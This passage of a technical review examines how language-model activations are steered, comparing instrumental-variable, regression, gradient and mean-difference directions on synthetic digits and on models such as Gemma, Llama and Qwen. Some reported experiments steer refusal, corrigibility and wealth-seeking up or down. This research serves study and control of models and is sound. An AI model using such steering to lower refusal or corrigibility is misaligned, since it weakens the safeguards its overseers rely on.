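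Cases 1 and 2 do test the encoder. The plain autoencoder in Case 1 has only two latent numbers to describe a whole picture. It uses them for the digit's shape, and its latent space groups pictures by digit, so 2SLS has no direction to find. The negative scores in the table come from the reconstruction. In Case 1, passing a picture through the plain autoencoder without any push lowers the outcome by 0.47, and the push then raises it by 0.06. The plain autoencoder's direction is therefore nearly useless, but it doesn't make the outcome worse.

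IRAE needs a fair amount of data. In Case 1, with 1,000 training images, its pushed digits still averaged 0.31 below the originals. The average change rose to 1.10 with 10,000 images, then fell to 0.69 with 30,000 and was 1.05 with the full set. The standard deviations were near 0.5, and the uneven results suggest that training was unstable.

The choice of penalty also matters. In Case 2, Lin and colleagues also replaced the linear kernel with a nonlinear measure of dependence between pairs of coordinates, which is closer to what the theorems require. IRAE's gain on the dense network fell from 1.54 to 0.35, and with 32 latent numbers instead of ten, the pushed digits scored 0.26 below the originals. Starting from the weights of a simpler IRAE model partly restored the gains, to 1.12 with ten latent numbers and 0.40 with 32. Lin and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear penalty is harder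 to train. The λ term alone reached 1.54, the same gain as the full loss with the linear kernel.

All the dense-network gains for IRAE are also at or near a ceiling. The average digit starts with 0.5 in each channel, so turning every digit white would raise the sum of the colours by 1.5, and turning every digit fully red would raise red by 0.5. The reported gains of 1.54, 1.58 and 0.55 are slightly above these limits, presumably because of how the clustering reads colours. A step of only 0.2 achieves about 90 per cent of these gains. With a long enough step, even a poor direction would reach the same scores, as long as it raised the right colours. The scores are therefore evidence that the steering moves the colours the right way, but not that its direction is accurate.

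### What OLS would do in the confounded cases

Lin and colleagues report no scores for an OLS direction in Case 3, but we can calculate one for the colours themselves. Ignoring the cut-offs at 0 and 1, the OLS coefficient on each colour is

1 − β/(α² + β²)

With α = β = 0.4, the regression coefficient is 1 − 0.4/0.32 = −0.25, so steering along the regression direction would darken the digit, even though brightening it raises the outcome. The sign is wrong for about 59 per cent of the values of α and β that the design can produce. Accounting for the cut-offs makes the bias larger, because they shrink a colour's variance more than its covariance with the confounder.

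Case 4 is more interesting, because only red matters and the instruments are mixed:

red = 0.5 + α(Z₁ − Z₂) + βU₁

green = 0.5 + α(Z₂ − Z₃) + βU₂

blue = 0.5 + α(Z₃ − Z₁) + βU₃

Y = red − U₁

The causal direction in colour coordinates is (1, 0, 0). The next calculation is again our own, and it ignores the cut-offs and sets both loadings to 0.4.

Each colour has variance 2 × 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.48. Any two colours share one instrument with opposite signs, so their covariance is −0.4² = −0.16. The rest of the outcome is η = −U₁, which has a covariance of −0.4 with red and none with green or blue. The bias formula for OLS multiplies these covariances by the inverse of

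Cov(D) = [[0.48, −0.16, −0.16], [−0.16, 0.48, −0.16], [−0.16, −0.16, 0.48]]

The first column of the inverse is (3.125, 1.5625, 1.5625). Multiplying it by −0.4 gives b = (−1.25, −0.625, −0.625), and so

θ_OLS = (1, 0, 0) + b = (−0.25, −0.625, −0.625)

Red is the only colour that affects the outcome, and its coefficient has the wrong sign. A unit push along this direction lowers red by 0.25/0.92 = 0.27 and lowers the outcome by the same amount, whereas the regression predicts a gain of 0.92.

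The coefficients on green and blue are large, although neither colour is connected with U₁, because the instruments cancel when the three colours are summed. The total brightness is 1.5 + 0.4(U₁ + U₂ + U₃), which depends only on the confounders. A bright digit is therefore likely to have a high U₁ and a low outcome, so the regression predicts Y better by using green and blue to measure brightness. But adding green to a digit or removing it has no effect on Y.

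The red coefficient is negative for roughly four in five of the values of α and β that the design can produce, again ignoring the cut-offs, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.4.

The cancellation also affects the instrumental regression. Since the instruments cannot change the total brightness, they move the colours only within a plane, and the matrix A has rank 2 for three colours. This violates the paper's condition that A have full row rank. Case 1, which has two instruments for three colours, also violates it, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Every vector of the form (1 + t, t, t) satisfies the instrumental equation, including (−1, −2, −2) at t = −2, which lowers red.

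The shortest of these vectors is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), the projection of (1, 0, 0) onto the plane. A 2SLS routine that uses a pseudoinverse returns this vector. A unit push along it raises red by 0.82 and lowers green and blue by 0.41 each. This raises the outcome by 0.82, compared with 1 for the causal direction, so the push is still effective with one dimension missing, as it is when there are too few instruments.

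A routine that inverts the near-singular matrix directly lacks this protection. In a finite sample, chance then determines t, and the push can be in either direction. With learned features, the result also depends on which features the encoder produces and how it scales them.

In the experiment, IRAE with the dense network raised red by 0.55 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 over 40 runs. With the plain autoencoder, red ended up 0.10 below the original, after reconstruction had lowered it by 0.16. Both used 2SLS, so they differ in their features, not in the type of regression.

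In Case 4, Lin and colleagues compare 2SLS with OLS on the same IRAE features and write that the OLS push does not make the digits redder. This is the only place in the paper where they steer along a regression direction with a confounded outcome, but they show only unscored images from one random seed. Our calculation gives a reason to believe the images, at least in colour coordinates. It would be easy to repeat the comparison over the same 40 seeds and measure the difference.

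### A probe that misses the error

The digit experiments score a push by the true outcome. Steering studies more often train a probe to recognise the target concept and count how often the probe detects it after the push. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports a simulation that uses both scores.

Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder for concept erasure, which removes a concept such as gender from a model's activations while keeping everything else. The encoder compresses the activations into a code, and training penalises any dependence between the code and the concept. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the activations from the code and a value of the concept. To steer, one gives the decoder a different value. They prove that this changes only the concept if reconstruction is perfect, the code is independent of the concept, the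 concept is independent of everything else that determines the activations, and a technical condition that rules out symmetries holds.

The last independence assumption rarely holds for text, and the simulation relaxes it gradually. The activations are 16 numbers computed from three normally distributed variables and a concept with four possible values. One of the three variables influences the concept, with a strength that ranges from 0, where the two are independent, to 1, where the variable determines the concept. Because Simai and colleagues wrote the function that produces the activations, they can calculate exactly what each example would look like if the concept changed and the three variables stayed the same.

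| Strength of the link | Probe recognises the new concept | Squared error after steering | Squared error if nobody steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.011 | 1.530 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.020 | 1.531 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.056 | 1.533 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0.118 | 1.537 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.206 | 1.544 |

The true error grows about nineteenfold while the result measured by the probe stays perfect. Simai and colleagues rightly stress that the error grows gradually and remains far below the error without steering. Even at full strength, steering removes about 87 per cent of the original error.

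The remaining error is probably a shift in the linked variable caused by steering the concept. When the two go together in the data, the code has to drop whatever part of the variable would reveal the concept, and the decoder then fills in a value typical for the new concept. If steering moved the variable all the way to that value, and if the error is an average over the 16 numbers, we calculate that this shift alone would contribute about 0.14 at full strength, which is most of the 0.206.

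A probe cannot detect this shift, because it measures only whether the concept is now present. If the linked variable also affected an outcome, steering the concept would change the outcome through both, even with a perfect probe score. For example, if polite texts in the training data tended to be long, someone who steered for politeness might also get longer answers.

### From simulated data to real models

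In all of these simulations, whoever wrote the equations also chose how strong the confounding was. We calculated that OLS would backfire in about 6 per cent of runs in one linear design and for about 80 per cent of the possible loadings in Case 4. We can't infer from either figure how often OLS backfires with a real encoder and real patients, since that depends on how strongly severity, prior knowledge or some other unmeasured cause drives the features.

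The simulations' equations also guarantee that the instruments are valid, so the results cannot settle doubts about whether the exclusion restriction holds on a real ward. The effect of a decoded treatment is built in too. In the digit experiments, a redder picture has a higher outcome by definition, but a real patient may not respond to an altered treatment as predicted.

A language model also differs from these designs in having thousands of activations instead of three colours. Nobody knows the function that produces these activations from the meaning of a text, or has a list of the true latent variables to check a steered activation against. Simai and colleagues, for instance, could calculate the true error only for their synthetic data. When they steer actual language models, they rely on probes, toxicity scores and measures of fluency. If the outcome is the model's own output, researchers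 can still compare the measured effect of a push with the effect the regression predicted.

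## Experiments on language models: regression coefficients against measured steering effects

Guo and colleagues compared the predicted and measured effects of pushing along single SAE latents in four language models. The predictions were usually far too large and often had the wrong sign. But other researchers have steered models successfully with directions found by regression or correlation, so it matters what they did differently.

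### What ordinary prompts leave undetermined

Let H be the activations at the edited layer, at every position after the first, and let F(H) be the log-probability of the correct answer. An edit adds a vector Δ to H. Steering adds the same Δ on every prompt, while ablation subtracts the latent's contribution, which varies by prompt. The intervention attribution is the average of Δᵀ∇F(H) over the prompts, where ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to H.

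Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues concerns what someone can learn about this quantity from activations and outputs alone. Let x₁ be the activations on one of the prompts, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to every difference between the observed activations. Now define a second output function:

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so F and F_ζ produce the same data and therefore the same correlations, differences in averages and regression coefficients. But their gradients differ by ζ, so the attributions differ by ūᵀζ, where ū is the average edit. Unless ū is a combination of the observed differences, ζ can be chosen to give the attribution any value, so observational scores do not determine even the sign of the edit's effect.

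With two prompts, for example, the data show how the output differs between the two sets of activations, but contain no information about the effect of a push at right angles to the line between them.

The strength of this result depends on the number of prompts and how much they vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences span at most ten directions out of thousands. In the median case, more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a steering edit lay outside that span. This is almost inevitable with so few prompts, and a larger collection would leave fewer directions outside the span. If natural activations varied in every direction, Proposition 1 would no longer apply, but a linear regression could still give the wrong answer for the distinct reasons set out in the paper's Theorem 1.

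### Three sources of error

Suppose we regress the output on one latent's score at the final position, where the score is the dot product of the activations with the latent's direction u. The coefficient β is the predicted change in the output when the activations move one unit along u. To first order, the actual change is uᵀγ, where γ is the average gradient of the output with respect to the activations.

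On ordinary prompts, a higher score usually comes with differences in other activations too. Let v be the vector of average differences that accompany a one-unit rise in the score. For steering, the theorem gives

β − uᵀγ = Stein residual + (v − u)ᵀγ

The last term is the omitted-variable term. For ablations, the theorem also subtracts an edit–gradient covariance.

The Stein residual is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts instead of the average local slope. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is its cube. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient is 3 at both. The residual is zero if the output is linear in the activations or if the activations are normally distributed.

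For the omitted-variable term, Guo and colleagues use H = (X, X), two activations that are always equal, with an output that depends only on the second. A probe on the first activation has a slope of exactly 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that activation raises the output by 1, but this edit does not change the output. Regressing on both activations would not help, because the coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data equally well. Adding 1 to both activations does raise the output by 1, so the probe's prediction is correct for a push along v = (1, 1) but wrong for a push along u = (1, 0).

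The edit–gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together. Suppose an activation is 0 or 2 equally often, the output is x²/4, and ablation sets the activation to zero. The probe's slope is 1/2 and the average edit is −1, so the predicted change is −0.5. The gradient is 0 where the activation is 0, and 1 where the activation is 2 and the edit is −2, so the average attribution is −1. The output actually falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −0.5, so the probe is right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. An attribution is only a first-order estimate, so it also needs to be checked against real edits.

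### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. They used eleven tasks, including naming capitals, completing antonyms and adding two numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755.

They fitted every probe within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length in tokens. In probes fitted across all the prompts of a task, differences in answer and length accounted for a median of 63 to 82 per cent of the coefficient. The errors below remain even though the grouping removes this source of confounding.

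The table combines three tests. The first and third use latents chosen by FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for dependence between latents. The second uses the ten latents per task with the largest regression coefficients.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the coefficient (median) | Coefficient has the opposite sign to the steering effect | Gradient gives the right sign for an ablation | Probe gives the right sign for an ablation |
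|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 50% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 43% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 21% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 40% | 97% | 35% |

In the second test, Guo and colleagues took 380 pairs of a latent and a task, and steered along each latent by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score in each direction. The attribution had the same sign as the measured effect in all 380 pairs and was almost exactly the same size. The regression coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

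The coefficients overstated the effects of some latents far more than others, so scaling the steering vector to unit length would not correct the overstatement. As predictions of the measured effects, the coefficients explained 28 per cent of the variance on Gemma-2-9B and about 3 per cent or less on the other models. A steering vector built from them would therefore give latents weights that were only weakly related to their effects. Guo and colleagues did not build such a vector, and a joint regression on many latents might predict the effects better.

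The shares of opposite signs in the table are not evidence of bias, because a simulation in which the coefficients were correct on average, but as noisy as the real ones, also gave opposite signs in 48 to 49 per cent of cases. There is stronger evidence in the 80 combinations where both the coefficient and the attribution differed significantly from zero. The signs were opposite in 22 of these, none of them on Gemma-2-9B. Among the latents chosen by FDFI, the signs were opposite in 27 of 141. Noise did not explain the error in size, because on every model all 20,000 simulated medians were closer to agreement than the observed median.

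Omitted activations account for only part of the error. In the steering test, the median size of the omitted-variable term was 51 to 65 per cent of the coefficient, and that of the Stein residual was 40 to 73 per cent. The coefficients also depended on which other variables the regression included. When Guo and colleagues added each FDFI latent's scores at neighbouring positions to its regressions, the coefficient on the final position changed sign in 108 of 361 cases, although the effect of the push had not changed.

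For ablations, the probes did worse than chance largely because the test counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. Depending on the model, 4 to 37 per cent of the combinations had a zero or negligible prediction despite a larger attribution, almost always because the latent was active only at earlier words. In a further 11 to 24 per cent, the prediction was larger but had the wrong sign.

Probes fitted to activity averaged over all positions nearly eliminated the zero predictions. Their predictions still typically overstated the attribution by a factor of 3 to 18, and had the opposite sign in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

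The attribution's advantage is clearest in tests with tiny pushes. A push of a quarter of a standard deviation typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent, which is far too little to be useful for steering. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried pushes as large as each latent's highest observed activation. For the FDFI latents, these larger pushes changed the first token of the model's preferred answer in 5 to 22 per cent of cases. The attribution still had the right sign in about 95 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 65 to 83 per cent for the coefficient. When the pushes were five times as large again, the attribution was off by more than half its own value for most of these latents.

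The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the others from 2024. The outcome was always the probability of a short, known answer. The algebra applies to larger models and longer answers, but the three errors could be much larger or smaller there.

### Why the remedy is a gradient, not an instrument

A researcher with access to a model's weights does not need an instrument, because a single backward pass computes the derivative of the output with respect to every activation. The gradient also distinguishes F from F_ζ, which ordinary prompts cannot do.

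An instrument would estimate the same gradient, but less efficiently. Determining the gradient on a single prompt by randomly perturbing the 4,096 activations at one position in Llama-3.1-8B would take at least 4,096 runs. Guo and colleagues needed one backward pass per prompt, and each analysis of each model took at most about two hours on a GPU.

The alternative, for large pushes and for outcomes with no simple gradient, is to make a real edit and measure the result. One such outcome is whether a sampled multi-step solution to a maths problem is correct. Neither gradients nor real edits deal with hidden confounders outside the model.

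### Directions that did steer as intended

*CorrSteer* uses standard benchmarks to test steering with latents chosen by their correlation with success. The main version takes the most positively correlated latent from each layer and adds all their directions during generation. A pruned version keeps only the latents that improve results in a validation test.

On Gemma-2 2B, the main version raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent. It also raised the share of harmful requests refused on HarmBench from 46.6 to 73.8 per cent. Control runs with shuffled outcomes or random latents did not reproduce these gains, so steering alone does not explain them.

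The gains were uneven. Accuracy barely changed on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, average accuracy fell from 54.4 to 40.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24 points over three runs. Pruning reduced this drop to about one point.

Pruning also roughly shows how often selecting by correlation yields a latent that doesn't help. On Llama-3.1 8B, 27 of the 31 candidates for HarmBench passed the validation test, as did 24 of 31 for MMLU, but only 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro. Some useful latents may have failed by chance. Even so, each of the 26 rejected for MMLU-Pro had the highest correlation with success in its layer.

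Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, steered along a direction taken directly from a regression. They studied verb bias, a verb's tendency to occur more often in one of two sentence structures, as in "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". Language models tend to repeat a structure that has just appeared in their input. Zhou and colleagues captured this tendency in vectors by averaging a model's activations at the verb after example sentences. Adding such a vector while the model processes a new sentence, without the examples, shifts its preference between the structures. The shift also depends on the bias of the verb in the examples.

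To find the direction for verb bias, they reduced 2,200 of these vectors to their first 50 principal components and scaled each component to unit variance. They then regressed the verbs' biases on the components. To change a vector's bias, they moved it along the fitted direction just far enough for the regression to predict the desired bias.

The edits worked in Llama-2-13B, and two smaller Llama 3 models gave similar results. With unedited vectors, example verbs that preferred the "to" structure pushed the model more strongly towards it. Reversing every verb's bias reversed this relation, and giving all the verbs the same extreme bias removed it. The second result is a little harder to interpret, because setting a bias to its limit probably required a large edit that could have obscured the differences between verbs.

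How well a property could be predicted was a poor guide to whether editing it would work. Edits to verb bias worked at layer 5, where the regression predicted the biases of held-out verbs only weakly. Zhou and colleagues also edited an "error signal", the difference between a verb's usual preference and the structure in the example sentence. At layer 10 a classifier could identify that structure almost perfectly, but editing the error signal had no effect. These edits began to work at layer 15.

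Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, built steering vectors from how often each SAE latent fires on different kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Given only a topic, the steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct asked the intended kind of question more than 90 per cent of the time for four of the seven kinds, as judged by a second language model. Fluency fell as steering strength increased. Morise's calculation also passes each candidate steering vector back through the SAE's encoder to estimate which latents would respond.

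### What the successful studies did differently

The standard of success was lower in these studies than in the work of Guo and colleagues, who asked whether a coefficient predicts the size and sign of one latent's effect. In *CorrSteer*, a group of latents only has to improve the average result, so some of them can be useless. The pruned version uses correlation only to shortlist latents, then tests them by intervention before using them.

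Ranking latents by correlation also avoids favouring those that barely vary. Ranking by coefficient favours them because the coefficient is a rescaled correlation, with the latent's standard deviation in the denominator.

Guo and colleagues' ablations of up to ten latents at a time are consistent with this. We calculate from their averages that ablating sets chosen by correlation changed the log-probability of the answer by 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, depending on the model, while ablating sets chosen by coefficient changed it by less than 0.03. The comparison is imperfect because the correlations used activity averaged over all positions and the coefficients used only the final one.

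In the verb-bias study, scaling the components changes the direction of the push. Let wⱼ be the OLS coefficient on the unscaled component j, and σⱼ the component's standard deviation. Scaling the component to unit variance changes the coefficient to σⱼwⱼ. Converting the edit back to activations multiplies it by σⱼ again, so the push along component j is proportional to σⱼ²wⱼ. Because principal components are uncorrelated, σⱼ²wⱼ equals the component's covariance with the outcome. The push therefore goes along Cov(D, Y) instead of the coefficient vector w. This is exact for OLS when the edit uses all 50 components, but only approximate for verb bias, where Zhou and colleagues used a regression suited to outcomes between 0 and 1 and edited the five components with the largest coefficients.

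In the example with H = (X, X), Cov(D, Y) points along (1, 1), which is the push whose effect the probe predicted correctly. More generally, suppose the output is linear in the activations, with gradient γ, and D contains all of them. Then Cov(D, Y) = Cov(D)γ, and a push along it changes the output in proportion to

γᵀCov(D)γ

This is never negative, and changing coordinates does not alter it. Pushing the activations in the way they naturally vary with the output is therefore safer than pushing along the coefficients. It can still fail if the output is strongly nonlinear, if D omits some of the activations, or if the labels describe something other than the model's output. For a binary label, mean-difference vectors point along Cov(D, Y), and some of them suppress the concept they detect.

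A push along Cov(D, Y) moves everything that varies with the outcome, so it also does not show which concept caused the change. With only 22 verbs, some other property, such as how common a verb is, could easily vary with bias and move along with it.

The design of the prompts may have helped too. Zhou and colleagues combined every verb with both structures, varied the other content words and averaged over ten sequences of sentences, which should weaken accidental links between verb bias and other properties of the sentences. They also restricted the edit to principal components of the observed vectors. This kept the edit within the span of the differences between those vectors, where Proposition 1 allows much less scope for unexpected effects. The single-latent pushes in the four-model experiments lay almost entirely outside that span.

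### Testing a latent before relying on it

Another way to choose a latent is to find one whose direction resembles a known concept direction. Bal (2026) tested this method in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and some SAE latent's direction was at least 0.90, then ablated and steered the matched latents.

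In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 never fired. Some of these latents had cosines above 0.999. Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 using 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a good match, and one of the matched latents was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

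Ignoring the sign is particularly dangerous when steering. The toy model sometimes stores two features as exact opposites along one line, so a latent that fires for one also matches the other perfectly if the sign is ignored. Adding that latent's direction to strengthen the second feature would weaken it instead. Bal therefore corrected the signs before steering and designed the auditing software to rule out a known type of sign error.

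In five such pairs, ablating the latent had exactly zero effect on a feature, while steering through the same latent changed that feature and little else. Researchers who plan to steer should therefore test latents by steering, because an ablation test alone would have ruled out latents that work for steering.

*SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) also examines how intervening on a single latent changes the output. Morise describes this line of work as measuring changes in next-word probabilities, and cites the paper as evidence that the latents easiest to interpret are not necessarily the most useful for steering. Guo and colleagues cite it to make the similar point that the inputs on which a latent is active need not predict the effect of intervening on it.

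Guo and colleagues' own results support selecting latents by their effect on the output. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to only 0.353. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, with an edit a quarter as long. They chose this example to illustrate the contrast, but they also ran a broader test on 28 combinations of model and task. In all 28, sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by coefficient. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, though the average advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear. The test somewhat favours attribution because it measures success by the size of the effect on the log-probability, which is what attribution estimates. A latent with a larger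 effect on one answer's probability may not make a better steering vector if steering with it also changes other things.

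## Experiments on language models: directions that detect a concept but suppress it

Guo and colleagues regressed the log-probability of an answer on the activity of a latent. Much of the work on steering instead starts from a yes-or-no label, such as whether a statement is true or whether a reply refuses a request. A direction fitted to such labels can separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly and still make the model show less of the concept when added to the activations.

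### Fitting a direction to a yes-or-no concept

The simplest direction is the mean difference, μ₊ − μ₋. Here μ₊ is the average activation vector on positive texts, which show the concept, and μ₋ is the average on negative texts, which do not.

The alternative is to train a classifier and use its weights. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. A linear support vector machine, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes it, looks for the boundary that separates the classes with the widest margin. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) has an explicit formula:

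w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The weights therefore differ from the mean difference by an inverse covariance matrix, just as OLS coefficients differ from Cov(D, Y).

Researchers usually measure how well a direction detects a concept by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive text has a larger dot product with the direction than a randomly chosen negative text. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

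### Why a classifier can put weight on an irrelevant variable

The inverse covariance matrix can produce misleading weights even when nothing is confounded. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two brain sensors. One sensor picks up the signal of interest s and a heartbeat d, and the other picks up only the heartbeat:

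x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal. This happens even if the heartbeat is unrelated to s, because the classifier uses x₂ only to subtract noise from x₁. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

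An irrelevant variable can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only x₁ differs between the classes, and

Σ = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

LDA gives weights proportional to (1, 2). Alone, x₁ correlates with the class at 0.83 and x₂ at 0.04, but the weighted sum correlates at 0.92. The weights are right for detecting the concept, but they misrepresent where it is.

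Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix, which neuroscientists call the Haufe transformation, corrects the problem. Here Σ(1, 2)ᵀ = (0.42, 0), which points along the difference in means. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this transformation but uses only the size of the resulting values, because regularisation and correlations between sources can still affect their sign. Steering also requires the sign.

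The effect of pushing a language model's activations along classifier weights depends on how later layers use those activations. Suppose two activations are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. If later layers compute x₁ − x₂, a unit push along the classifier weights raises the result by 1.41, and a unit push along the mean difference, (1, 0), raises it by 1. If they use only x₁, the classifier push raises it by 0.71 and the mean-difference push by 1. If they compute x₁ + 2x₂, the classifier push lowers the result by 0.71, while the mean-difference push still raises it by 1.

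### Logistic regression against the mean difference

An early comparison on language models favoured the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that logistic regression can miss the direction of a concept "even in the absence of confounding features". If a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from the unrelated feature. They also proved that logistic regression finds the LDA direction when data are unlimited and the two classes have equal covariances.

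They fitted directions to simple statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They then added each direction to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary and subtracted it from the activations on true ones. A score of 0 means this had no effect on whether the model called a statement true. A score of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or called true statements false as confidently as it did false ones.

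With directions fitted to the city statements, the results for two sizes of the LLaMA-2 model were:

| Model | Direction | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Mean difference | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark report that the mean difference steered better in seven of eight conditions, though its advantage was much smaller in the larger model. None of the directions they tested had the opposite of the intended effect.

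Some of the mean-difference direction's lead may come from its longer pushes. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that it would turn an average false statement into an average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe. We calculate that this makes the logistic push equal to the projection of the mean difference onto the weight vector, so it is shorter than the mean-difference push unless the two are parallel. In the LDA example of Haufe and colleagues, the same rule would give a push of (0.6, 1.2) along the weight vector and (3, 0) along the mean difference, which would move x₁ five times as far. Comparing the directions at equal lengths, over a range of lengths, would settle whether length contributes to the lead.

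Torop and colleagues say the mean difference later became popular because it is effective. They cite a 2025 evaluation by Im and Li, which also found directions from principal component analysis less effective. But experiments by Torop and colleagues show that steering along a mean difference can also have the opposite of the intended effect.

### Inverted steering vectors

Torop and colleagues steered individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier words. They added α times a head's mean-difference vector to its output and measured how strongly the model then showed the concept. They call a vector an inverted steering vector if it meets three conditions:

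1. It detects the concept well. The AUC had to be at least 0.85, or 0.80 for truthfulness.
2. It has a large effect in the wrong direction. The effect score is the highest average concept score at any α of zero or below, minus the lowest at any α of zero or above.
3. The concept score falls fairly steadily as α rises. The rank correlation between the two had to be −0.5 or lower, where −1 means that every increase in α lowers the score.

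Values of α that spoil the model's output do not count. Both ranges include α = 0, so the effect score cannot be negative, even for a vector that works normally. The rank correlation therefore has to distinguish inverted vectors from regular ones, and its threshold of −0.5 is fairly loose.

Torop and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for short-term reward) and a form of corrigibility (willingness to accept a more harmful goal). For each of the 15 model and concept pairs, they used multiple-choice questions to select the three inverted vectors with the largest effects, then measured those vectors again on new questions. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97 but had a rank correlation of −1, so a stronger push towards wealth-seeking always produced less of it.

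The 45 selected vectors show that inversion occurs in every combination, but they cannot be used to estimate how common it is, because the study took three from each combination. The problem in the sensor example cannot explain the inversion, because these vectors are mean differences, not classifier weights.

### Predicting the sign without generating text

Testing every head by generating and grading answers would be slow, so Torop and colleagues looked for a sign test that needs only the model's activations on questions:

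1. Push one head along its mean-difference vector while the model reads a question.
2. At the last word of the question, take each later head that detects the concept well and measure how far its output moves along its own mean-difference vector.
3. Average this movement over many questions, and divide by the normal spread of that head's values along the vector.
4. Repeat with different values of α and fit a line. Its slope is the later head's representation response.
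5. Average the responses of all these later heads.

A negative average means the later heads shift as if the concept were absent, even though the push made it look more present in the steered head. The sign of this average correctly classified 81 per cent of the 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors. The average had an AUC of 0.91, which rose to 0.99 among the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects. For one value of α on the corrigibility questions, computing the responses in Gemma took about 3 seconds, while generating the steered answers took almost 3 minutes.

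Torop and colleagues used the test to modify Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method that picks the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all along their mean differences. Their version reverses the push in any head with a negative average response. They tried to promote and to suppress each concept in each model, for a total of 30 experiments. A separate language model graded the written answers.

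The modified version did better in 27 of the 30, by between 0.9 and 138 per cent. The largest gain was for corrigibility in Gemma, and all three failures were in Qwen. Gemma's unsteered truthfulness score was 0.71. When the aim was to raise it, standard ITI left it at 0.71, while the modified version raised it to 0.82. When the aim was to lower it, standard ITI raised it slightly, to 0.75, and the modified version lowered it to 0.65.

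These gains are also indirect evidence of how common inversion is. If the test is right for 81 per cent of heads, whether or not they are inverted, following it leaves 19 per cent with the wrong sign. By our calculation, this is an improvement only if more than 19 per cent had the wrong sign before, so inversion may affect a sizeable minority of the heads that ITI chooses. The estimate is rough, because the 81 per cent comes from vectors selected for their strong effects, and an error matters little in a head that barely affects the output. It is also rough because Torop and colleagues chose the number of heads and the step size separately for each method.

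### Reversals on some inputs but not others

An inverted vector lowers the concept score on average, so reversing its sign helps. But this does not solve the problem when the same vector has opposite effects on different inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, call an input anti-steerable if steering has the opposite of the intended effect on it.

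They added mean-difference vectors to a whole layer of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour and views. For each question, they measured how much the model favoured the answer that matched the behaviour at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the results. A question is anti-steerable if the slope is negative. In Torop and colleagues' summary, 3 to 50 per cent of questions are anti-steerable, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

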